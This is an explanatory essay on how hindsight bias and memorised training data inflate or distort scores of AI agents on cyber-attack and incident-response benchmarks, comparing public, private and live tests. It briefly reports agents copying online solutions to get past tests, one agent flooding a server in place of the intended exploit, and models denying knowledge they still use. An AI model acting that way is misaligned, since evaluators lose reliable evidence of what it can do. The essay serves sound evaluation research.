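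Blank and colleagues, whom Rubin quotes, tested in 2026 whether researchers who register their hypotheses in advance show less hindsight bias. They found no support for the idea and concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. Its parts also don't always occur together. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their expectations shifted towards what had happened, but their ratings of the outcome's foreseeability and inevitability went down.

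A builder or reader who knows how an incident ended will probably misjudge its difficulty somewhat, but the shift may not be as large as the 23 points in the Gurkha example.

### Trying to set the outcome aside

Telling people to ignore what they knew barely helped in Fischhoff's experiments. He gave 80 students the outcomes and asked them to answer as they would have without them. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who didn't know the outcomes, compared with the original 10.8. The two groups' estimates nearly matched for the British victory (29.8% against 29.4%), which Fischhoff could explain only as chance. Another 94 students had to guess how people who didn't know the outcome would answer, and those who knew it guessed 8.7 points too high. This last task is the closest to judging a test, because a reader has to imagine how hard the case is for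 an agent that hasn't read the solution.

Heuer adds that briefing people on the bias and telling them to compensate for it didn't help either. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff agrees that warnings have no discernible effect, but suggests that helping people reconstruct their past perspective might reduce the bias.

To check for hindsight, Heuer proposed asking whether the opposite outcome, had it occurred, would have seemed predictable from the same information. If someone can explain a Gurkha victory as easily as a British one, the account wasn't enough to predict the winner.

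Roese and Vohs call considering the opposite a consistently effective remedy for hindsight bias. In one study they describe, physicians who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less bias than those who didn't, though some remained. They advise against asking for more than two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of a fourth may take the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome was inevitable. Guilbault and colleagues, however, found that hindsight bias was just as large in studies that tried to reduce it as in other studies. But their comparison combines all kinds of remedies, so it could miss one that works. Barnard College describes an attempt by the psychologist Lisa Son that appeared to backfire, in which participants had to imagine the mind of someone who didn't know the answer.

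Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, had more success by removing the outcome from view. Ninety students judged a scenario that stated its outcome and gave that outcome an average probability of 58.9%. When they judged the scenario again without the sentence stating the outcome, the average fell to 49.2%, close to the 49.8% given by students who had never learned the outcome.

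The students had read about hindsight bias beforehand, so they may have lowered their figures because they guessed what the experimenters expected. Still, the result counts against Heuer's view that nobody can recover an earlier state of mind. Two weeks later, the students' judgements followed whichever estimate they had given last, biased or not. An evaluator who first rates an incident's difficulty with the post-mortem open may therefore keep to that rating for some time.

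### What the builder leaves out

No published experiment seems to have tested hindsight bias in people who build or grade agent evaluations. Applying the existing research to them means extrapolating from students who judged short stories to engineers who build computer networks. The closest support comes from accident investigation. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper quotes Woods and colleagues, who warn that reviewers who know the outcome tend to simplify the situation people faced at the time, with its uncertainties and competing demands.

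When a builder works from a post-mortem, its writers have already done much of this simplifying. They have picked out the clues that turned out to matter and put them in order, and they have little reason to list the hundreds of log entries that looked just as suspicious and meant nothing. Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias grows when people can fit events into a coherent story, and a good post-mortem provides one. If the builder recreates what the document describes, the test may include the clues that mattered but few of the misleading entries.

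Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator had 20 plausible leads, only one of which was right, and time to follow three. Someone choosing blindly would find the right lead 15% of the time. If the test's builder recreates only the right lead and three others, an agent that chooses blindly and can still follow three will find it 75% of the time. Its score would rise by 60 percentage points without any recall or skill at telling good leads from bad ones.

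The simulated Equifax breach has very little noise, since every machine is either a way in or a target and none is a dead end. Limited resources could explain this without hindsight, because every extra machine costs money to run and a small team can only build so much. But whatever the reason, the test is easier than the real breach, and a reader who knows the story is unlikely to notice what the builders left out.

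Fischhoff compares reasoning from a known outcome to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone entering at the front could get lost. Builders of a range do something similar when they start from the stolen data and work back to the way in. This can confirm that the route exists, but it doesn't show them where an attacker would have gone wrong.

### What the grader rewards

Hindsight can affect grading if the grader treats the route people took as the only correct one. The risk is low when a program checks only whether the agent reached a goal, such as copying a planted file. It is higher in incident investigation, where an expert writes a checklist from the known answer. An agent that finds a real weakness the official investigators overlooked might get no credit. If a language model grades with the checklist, its grades will reflect any hindsight in it.

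Roese and Vohs describe a related error, myopia, in which people settle on one explanation and stop looking for others. Breaches rarely have only one cause, and the Government Accountability Office named four factors behind the Equifax breach. If most of the marks on a checklist were for the unpatched flaw, a report that concentrated on the failure to separate the databases would score too low.

The Pylint bug-repair task uses the historical solution as its standard, so a correct repair can fail because of a function name. The tests came straight from the original fix, so nobody had to misjudge the repair, but the effect on scores is the same as if someone had. Accepting any route doesn't fully solve the problem either, since CAISI found an agent that flooded a server instead of using the flaw.

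### What the reader finds obvious

A step that looks obvious in a report can still be hard to find and carry out. A reader who knows how the intruders got into Equifax may feel that any competent agent would look for passwords on the web server, but the early models that failed on the simulated breach presumably knew the story too.

Hindsight of this kind leads readers to underrate a success. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, the weight of a success depended on how often a model could succeed from memory alone, which readers usually have to guess. Suppose an able model would pass a test 90% of the time and a model that only remembers the case would pass 30% of the time. A success then triples the odds that the model is able and raises a reader's confidence in its ability from 25% to 50%. If hindsight makes the reader double the odds of success for both models, the estimated pass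 rates become 95% and 46%. The same success then only roughly doubles the odds of ability, and the reader's confidence rises to about 41%.

The feeling that a case was easy may be partly justified. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who has seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, and then hears that they have won a fifth. The judge should raise the estimate of the Gurkhas' chance of winning above 50%. Similarly, real intruders got through Equifax's network, which is some evidence that it was easy to get through, but it is a mistake to infer more than one event justifies.

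Readers can adapt Heuer's question and ask whether a failure by the agent would have seemed just as natural as its success. Some would attribute a failure to the complexity of the network and a success to the fame of the breach, so their opinion of the model would be the same either way. Writing down an expected score before the test makes this harder, and the Nixon study shows why remembering the expected score is a poor substitute.

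### When the question gives away the answer

The agent's training data may also include the incident's outcome. Forecasting researchers have studied this problem closely because they rely on backtesting, where a model can repeat an outcome from its training data as if it were a prediction.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can sometimes work out the answer without remembering anything. They imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and already knows the answer. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could be sure that it was no. A real example is a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can rule out yes, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

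They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way. Because news covers what happened, questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports also contain details that nobody would have asked about beforehand, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. On one set of yes-or-no questions made from news articles, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

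Incident-based tests probably give away something similar, though Paleka and colleagues don't discuss them. An agent in a copy of a breached network can infer that there is a way in, since nobody would build the test otherwise. An agent given a folder of logs and asked to investigate can infer that something happened. A real attacker might give up on a network that seems secure, and a real security team doesn't know in advance whether an alert means anything. None of the checks for recall would detect this advantage, because the agent doesn't need to have read about the incident. Including cases where nothing happened would reduce it.

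Paleka and colleagues also warn against relying on a model's answers about its own cutoff. GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, answered that it had no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When told that its knowledge ran to November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, although officials did not announce the meeting until 8 November. The researchers can't confirm that the model had learned the date, because the press was already discussing a visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

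### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The simplest safeguard in backtesting is an instruction, such as telling the model to answer as if it were 1 December 2019. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, examined how well such instructions work by auditing the explanations that models gave for their forecasts. Their method has four steps:

1. They split each explanation into single factual claims.
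2. They establish when each claim first became public. A claim leaks if that was after the date in the instruction.
3. They have the model forecast again from many different selections of its claims. A claim's weight, called its Shapley value, is the average difference it makes to the forecast when they add it to a selection.
4. They calculate how much of the total weight belongs to leaked claims:

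*leakage = combined weight of the leaked claims ÷ combined weight of all claims*

The weights don't depend on direction, so a leaked claim counts whether it raised or lowered the forecast. The third step makes the audit more than a simple count, since a leaked fact that a model mentions in passing does less damage than one that decides the answer.

They applied the audit to 2,769 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 1,942 had answers that the models could have learned in training, and 827 were settled after every model's cutoff. With only the date instruction, leakage on the first group was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the second group it was between 0.2% and 0.6%, which shows how often the audit raises a false alarm. The instruction therefore let some later knowledge through, but not much on ordinary questions.

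Some tasks leaked much more. For three of them, Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-35B's scores when it had only the date instruction with its scores when it also had to check its own claims for leaks. Scores run from 0 to 1, but each task has its own scale.

| Task | Leakage with the date instruction alone | Score with the date instruction alone | Score after the model reviewed its claims |
|---|---|---|---|
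| Rank shares by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020 | 26.0% | 0.704 | 0.602 |
| Estimate basketball players' new salaries | 58.5% | 0.635 | 0.555 |
| Predict US Supreme Court decisions | 11.7% | 0.815 | 0.813 |

The share-ranking result is the most striking, because nobody in early December 2019 could have known that a pandemic would soon disrupt the markets. A score of 0.5 on that task means the predicted and true rankings are unrelated, so the fall from 0.704 to 0.602 halves the correlation between them, from 0.41 to 0.20. In the court cases, earlier decisions and legal argument already supported a good prediction, so removing later knowledge barely reduced performance.

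Zhang and colleagues treat such falls as a measure of how much of a score came from contamination. This is a slight overstatement, because a cautious review can also remove legitimate evidence, and their audit resolves vague dates strictly, for example by treating "2023" as the last day of that year. A bigger weakness is that the audit covers only what a model writes down. On the 1,942 questions, reviewing the claims cut Qwen's leakage from 5.2% to 1.6%, but its accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 79.9%. The leaked claims may have had little effect on its answers, or the model may have kept using the leaked information without stating it.

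### Denying knowledge and then using it

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the second possibility in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. They collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, including inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. For each fact, they asked a model to choose the right value from a short list. In a separate question, they asked it to choose a value and also state whether it knew the answer or was guessing. They measured accuracy on 1,340 of the facts, leaving out prices and other figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. They kept all the interest-rate decisions but, because most left rates unchanged, gave equal weight to rises, cuts and no change in the scoring. Chance accuracy on the 1,340 facts was about 27%.

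GPT-5 got 76% of the questions right but reported knowing only 38% of the facts. When it reported not knowing a fact, it was still right 61% of the time. When asked for Intel's closing share price in January 2021, it reported not knowing but picked $55.51, which was correct. When told that the date was 31 December 2020 and asked to predict the same price, it again reported not knowing and picked $55.51.

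The table compares the models' predictions with and without a past date in the instructions.

| Model | Claimed to know the outcome, without a past date and with one | Answered correctly, without a past date and with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39%, then 1% | 76%, then 75% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63%, then 0% | 41%, then 41% |
| GPT-4o | 33%, then 4% | 43%, then 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37%, then 46% | 44%, then 43% |

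For three of the four models, the instruction nearly eliminated claims of knowledge without changing accuracy. Without the denials, a reader might have suspected recall. Excluding the facts a model claimed to know didn't solve the problem either. Of the facts from before its knowledge cutoff that GPT-5 said it didn't know, it got 75% right, compared with 33% of later facts.

"Denying" may be too strong a word. A model that half remembers a price could reasonably say that it doesn't know the price and still choose correctly from four options. GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when it claimed knowledge, so its claims reflected real differences in confidence. Recognising a figure in a list is also easier than producing it unprompted, and Qian and colleagues note that the results might differ for statements in a model's own words. But the distinction hardly matters for backtesting, because half-remembered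 outcomes also inflate a score.

If the finding carries over from multiple-choice questions to long tasks, telling an agent to ignore what it knows about an incident could remove the evidence of recall from the transcript without changing the score. An agent told to act as if it had never heard of the Equifax breach could stop naming the flaw in its remarks and still attack the same program in the same way. The best evidence that GPT-5.2 had remembered the Django fix was a comment about version numbers in its reasoning. An instruction to forget later versions might have removed that comment and left the remembered parameter in the code.

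Training may work better than instructions. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) trained two Qwen models to respect whatever cutoff date a question states. The models produce several answers to each question. If any answer contains a claim from after the date, the training rewards only the removal of such claims. Otherwise, accuracy counts too. This reduced leakage of later information from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Performance held steady on tasks that are hard to predict from earlier information and rose on the others.

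Steady performance is encouraging only if the models reasoned from evidence instead of memory. The training checks the evidence a model lists and the date of each item, so a model could also pass by remembering the answer and listing acceptable evidence for it. Zhang and Stadie describe the method as teaching models to use their knowledge with discipline, and don't claim that it erases that knowledge.

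### How a model differs from a person with hindsight

A model's memory of an incident is only loosely comparable to human hindsight bias. The students in Fischhoff's experiments judged how likely a British victory had been, whereas an agent that remembers an incident has to perform a task with part of the answer already available. The agent's memory can therefore change the score itself, before human hindsight distorts how people interpret it.

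The errors can also run in opposite directions. People who learn an answer tend to exaggerate how much they knew before, but GPT-5 claimed to know much less than it did. Two small Qwen models in Qian and colleagues' work did exaggerate: they claimed to know about 70% of the facts and got fewer than 40% right. An evaluator therefore can't apply one standard correction to what models say about their own knowledge.

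Hindsight bias in people also requires a time when they didn't know the outcome, as when they made forecasts before Nixon's trips. A model that learned the whole Equifax record in training has no earlier forecast to misremember. The closest equivalent is a different model whose training data ends before the event. Qian and colleagues tested several models that researchers had built for this purpose, but these have at most 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. They scored close to chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs, so their results couldn't show what a capable but uninformed model would do.

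Models are easier to study than people in one respect. If an agent's instructions reveal the outcome, evaluators can delete it and start a new conversation in which the agent has no memory of it. Salmen's students came surprisingly close to this when the outcome disappeared from the page, but they had still read it. Evaluators can't use this method to remove what a model learned in training, because that knowledge is present in every new conversation.

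## Testing on cases with no public record

All the checks described so far use documented cases and try to work out how much the documentation helped the agent. Evaluators can also test an agent on a case that nobody has written up. If it succeeds, it can't have remembered the incident, but it may have remembered a flaw or a technique, because new networks contain old software and the same techniques work against many networks.

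Cases with no public record come from four main sources: private scenarios modelled on real incidents, confidential incident files, competitions that are still running, and networks built without a planned attack path.

### Private scenarios modelled on real incidents

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a benchmark from the security company that also worked on Anthropic's capture-the-flag tests. The agent has to carry an attack through many dependent stages in a simulated company. The company may have monitoring tools that react to the agent, simulated employees it can try to deceive, and recordings of meetings in which somebody mentions a password. Irregular builds the scenarios in four steps:

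1. It studies real cyber incidents in depth.
2. It extracts the decisions the attackers made, the constraints they worked under and the conditions they found.
3. It turns these into an attack tree, a diagram that branches wherever the attacker has a choice and records what each step requires.
4. It builds a new environment that resembles a real organisation and fits the tree.

Irregular writes that this "ensures we test reasoning rather than memorization". The fourth step supports part of that claim, because the machine names, passwords and layout of a new network aren't in any training data and the agent has to find them. Irregular also keeps the scenarios private, which makes it hard for later models to learn them.

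The first three steps are the problem because they carry the incident's sequence of events into the new environment. If the source were the Equifax breach, for example, an agent that remembered it would still have a reason to look for a password file, even if the company had a different name. Irregular also says it builds the sequences of decisions from scratch, which would prevent this, but that claim is hard to reconcile with extracting attackers' decisions from real incidents. Irregular doesn't name the incidents, so readers can't judge how famous they are.

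Irregular reports no test of its claim. It doesn't say whether models can recognise the source incidents, which Wang and colleagues did check for ROGUE-AI, and it gives no scores on faithful copies of those incidents for comparison. The limitations it lists are that simulations are artificial, that its measures of accumulating error are coarse, and that it doesn't yet cover groups of agents or different model settings. None of them concerns memory, although in its table of test types Irregular lists "contamination risk" as a weakness of full attack simulations.

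The scores are still useful for comparing models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeds in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solves 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. If the scenarios have stayed private, better memory of the case can't explain the newer model's higher score, whereas it could on the simulated Equifax breach. Testing a company's model normally means sending the scenarios through the company's own systems, so keeping them private depends on the company not training on the logs.

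### Real incidents from confidential files

SecRespond and SIR-Bench both seem to test agents on real incidents that nobody has published. Neither quite does.

Wang and colleagues built each of the ten ranges in SecRespond from "a distinct compromised cloud host" that they had compromised themselves. They designed each attack, set up a machine with published flaws or common configuration mistakes, attacked it over a network and froze a copy of its disk. They used 372 machines that real intruders had broken into to guide their choice of scenarios, but did not include those machines in the test. So there was no public account of the ten intrusions when the researchers ran their tests, although the flaws and mistakes they exploited are well documented.

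The agent receives the frozen disk and the alerts from a security product, and has to report what happened and plan the repairs. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions set off an alert. None of the 23 models found and fixed everything on any range. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning on nine ranges, and refused to work on the tenth.

The easiest range uses a flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library, that made news around the world in 2021. Wang and colleagues put the high scores down to the models' familiarity with the flaw. Averaging their results over all the models gives a way to check:

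| Way in | Ranges | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| The Log4j flaw | 1 | 85% |
| Other published software flaws | 3 | 65% |
| Configuration weaknesses | 4 | 68% |
| Insecure business software or a malicious package | 2 | 61% |

Having a CVE entry evidently gave the models no general advantage. Only the famous flaw, Log4j, stands out, and its range also has a simple, linear attack. A range built around an exposed Docker service is equally simple, but the models averaged 74% there, 11 points less than on Log4j. For planning the repairs, though, the two averages are 56% and 54%. We would expect this pattern if fame helped the models identify the flaw but not clean up files they had never seen. With only one famous range, the difference could also come from something else about that machine.

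SIR-Bench is closer to a test on unpublished incidents. Begimher and colleagues at Amazon Web Services took 129 incident patterns from the company's internal response records and removed everything that could identify a customer. They rebuilt similar cloud environments, replayed the attacks and collected the logs. A language model then wrote variations with new names, regions and times, or with different techniques for the same goal, and security engineers rejected about 15% of them. The benchmark has 794 cases, about six per pattern, so they are less varied than 794 separate incidents would be.

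No model is likely to have read those internal records. But the attacks are of well-known types, such as guessing passwords, using leaked keys and finding storage left open to the public, which cloud security guides have covered in detail for years.

SIR-Bench also includes 319 cases in which the agent has to recognise that the alert was harmless, so an agent can't assume there was an attack to find. The agent that Begimher and colleagues built identified 97.1% of the real attacks but raised a false alarm in 26.6% of the harmless cases.

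Their results on the depth of the agent's investigations are less reliable. They report that the agent found 41.9% of the facts that went beyond the original alert. That can't be the overall figure, because they give the same figure for the best of the four attack types, and the others range from 18.0% to 35.7%. Weighting the four types by number of cases gives about 34%. They also report that the agent made at least five new findings in 68.4% of attacks but at least three in only 64.6%, which is impossible.

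The paper reports no scores for other agents, and its human figures come from general operational data, not from analysts working on the same cases. The 97.1% score is evidence that an agent can spot unpublished attacks, but because the set includes no famous incidents, it can't show how much publication would raise or lower the score.

### Competitions that are still running

A capture-the-flag contest in progress has no walkthroughs yet. *CTFusion* therefore enters agents in live contests under a single team account. Separate accounts would distort the rankings, but with a shared account, the first agent to solve a challenge would close it for the others. So a program between the agents and the contest keeps a separate record for each agent. It passes on only the first correct flag for each challenge and checks later ones itself.

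The experiment tested three models that are now old (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), each with two agent programs, in five contests from 2025. Together they solved 6.3% of the live challenges. On 180 old challenges from 2017 to 2023, with the same budget of about $3 an attempt, they solved 14.4%. Each model's solve rate was a little over twice as high on the old challenges as on the live ones.

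If the two sets were equally hard, more than half of the successes on old challenges would have depended on the public record. The only evidence that they were equally hard is the weights that CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, gives to whole contests, and a contest's weight is a poor guide to the difficulty of its individual challenges. *CTFusion* therefore calls its results indicative and doesn't claim to have separated difficulty from contamination.

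The paper also has two experiments on the old challenges alone, including the web search comparison described earlier. Across three models and 180 challenges, search raised the number of successes from 68 to 130. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating, so copying could account for all 62 additional successes. But the agents might have solved some of those challenges anyway, so copying may explain only part of the gain. The live results come from agents without web search, so they can't show how much search helps when there is no solution online.

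In the other experiment, the agent's prompt included the instruction "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment." Successes for two of the models fell from 49 in 360 to 35 in 360. *CTFusion* interprets this drop as a sign that much of the original score came from remembered solutions. But the drop could easily be chance (p is about 0.10 if the results are independent). An agent could also take the instruction as a ban on everything it learned in training, including how to solve such puzzles. Qian and colleagues found that instructions of this sort can stop a model from disclosing its knowledge without stopping it from using that knowledge. Testing the same instruction on live challenges would have been a useful control, because those challenges had no known solutions to suppress.

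### A network with no planned way in

Simulated networks usually contain an attack route that their builders put there. AISI describes its ranges as expert-built networks with vulnerabilities arranged into attack chains. Keeping such a range private stops models from reading the solution, but the range still has a solution that a human expert thought of.

AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The network follows many of the standard practices for defending a company. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether models can find and exploit an attack path that nobody put there on purpose. The builders therefore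 had no intended solution that could leak.

| Model | Runs in which it compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The two Astra models worked without human help. Constantin reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before.

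AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out that the results don't reflect what people can do with the public versions, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The task was therefore somewhat easier than AISI had planned. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs put its true success rate on this network above about 74%, but they don't show how well it would do on other networks.

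Even so, this is strong evidence of ability beyond recorded cases, because the models could not have remembered a route that the network's builders had not planned. The models probably knew a lot about the network's software and the usual ways of attacking it, but so would any professional attacker, and that knowledge is useful on other networks too.

Irregular has similar evidence from real products. In its FrontierCyber tests, the agent gets a goal on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, again with no planted flaw. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra achieved 86 of 226 goals and GPT-5.6 Sol 34. Some goals can be reached using a public flaw, and Irregular doesn't give separate totals, so the 86 can't all be counted as successes without a public record. But during the tests GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several new flaws, including one in the latest release of a widely used database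 and one in a common browser's JavaScript engine (with the browser's protective sandbox turned off). These are hard to explain as recall of any kind, because no account of the flaws had been published.

### What this means for older scores

The Zero Energy result doesn't show that earlier models had also been demonstrating real ability. What GPT-6.2 Astra could do doesn't establish whether Claude Sonnet 4.5, a different and much weaker model from a year earlier, remembered its exploit for the simulated Equifax breach.

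GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy doesn't show that it had memorised the repairs when it stopped nearly every crash on SEC-bench, a set of recorded flaws. The two tests differ in much more than whether a public record exists. The agent has to attack a whole hardened network on Zero Energy but only mend one program on SEC-bench, so a model with no memory of any case could fail the first and do well on the second. To measure recall, evaluators need recorded and unrecorded cases that are otherwise alike, and Zero Energy has no recorded counterpart.

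A case can also be easy even if no solution has been published. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* covers a report by the consultancy Booz Allen in which models scored near the maximum on a flaw the testers had planted. On a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large production library, all nine frontier models scored zero. The planted flaw was presumably just as new to the models, but it was easier to find. An evaluator who tested only on that flaw would have avoided contamination but badly overestimated what the models could do.

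### What evaluators give up

The approaches involve different compromises:

| Test | Can outsiders inspect the cases? | Can evaluators use it again on later models? | What can memory still supply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | No | Yes, while it stays secret | Techniques, and perhaps the plot of the source incident |
| SecRespond | Yes, it is public | Yes, but later models may have trained on it | The published flaws, and techniques |
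| SIR-Bench | Once Amazon releases it, as planned | Yes, with the same risk after release | Common attacks on cloud services |
| Live contests | Yes, after the contest | Not as new challenges | Techniques, and similar old puzzles |
| Zero Energy | Partly, through AISI's technical report | Yes, while the network and any solutions stay private | Known weaknesses in ordinary software, and techniques |

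Secrecy is the most serious drawback. OpenAI found faulty tests in many of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks because its engineers could read the tests, and outsiders could measure the leak of later code history because the tasks and transcripts were public. A private benchmark may have similar faults, but only its owner can find them. The mistaken belief that Anthropic's tests with Irregular were offline lasted for months, even though both companies had everything they needed to check it. Review by an outside body, as with the design of Zero Energy, partly remedies this by giving readers someone else's judgement to rely on, but they still can't check the details themselves.

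Difficulty is also harder to judge without a public record. A recorded incident shows that somebody managed it. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, the failure alone could not show whether the model was too weak or the network was impossible to break into. Evaluators could rule out the second explanation only because other models succeeded. Irregular has to predict how hard its FrontierCyber goals are, and its predictions worked poorly for GPT-5.6 Sol, which achieved 14% of the "easy" goals, 15% of the "medium" ones and 17% of the "hard" ones. GPT-6 Astra also did better on the hard goals than on the medium ones. The results matched expectations only in the top category, "elite", where neither model achieved any goals.

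Scores on new cases are hard to compare over time. If a model solves 10% of this year's contest challenges and its successor solves 15% of next year's, the successor may be better or next year's challenges may be easier. Live contests also end before evaluators can repeat their runs, so *CTFusion* reports success rates without margins of error.

### Keeping a stable set beside a renewed one

Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which evaluators keep one set of security tasks unchanged, to compare models over the years, and regularly renew a second set from recently disclosed flaws and current competitions. The researchers liken a good benchmark to a consumer price index. Statisticians update the index's basket of goods as people's shopping changes, and the tasks should likewise change as companies replace their software and attackers change their methods.

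They describe several sources of new tasks. Organisers could hold a fresh round every few months, as some competitions for automated bug-finding tools do. A program could generate tasks from the CVE catalogue at regular intervals, or agents could search the latest versions of real software for flaws and turn them into tests for other agents. The last option risks circularity, because the model that sets the test may share blind spots with the model that takes it. SIR-Bench carries some of the same risk because it uses a language model to write its variations, though engineers review the results.

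The most ambitious option is to test agents on live systems, where companies already pay outside researchers to find bugs. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up both safety and comparability, so they prefer the mixture.

With both sets, a reader could check whether scores on the old tasks rise faster than scores on the new ones. If successive models went from 50% to 80% on the stable set but only from 40% to 45% on the renewed one, much of the apparent progress would probably be familiarity with the old tasks. But the new tasks might also have become harder. Statisticians deal with the equivalent problem by pricing the old and new baskets of groceries in the same month, and evaluators could run the same model on the outgoing and incoming tasks. This works less well for models because a model may remember the outgoing tasks but can't remember the incoming ones, so a lower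 score on the new set may reflect lost recall as well as any added difficulty.

Renewal also can't remove what a model has learned about tests in general. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that a model which knows how people usually build capture-the-flag challenges will do better on a new one, even if it is no better at security, but they don't test this. If they are right, live contests would be affected too, since each new challenge follows the conventions of thousands of old ones, whereas a network like Zero Energy has no puzzle-setter whose habits a model could learn.
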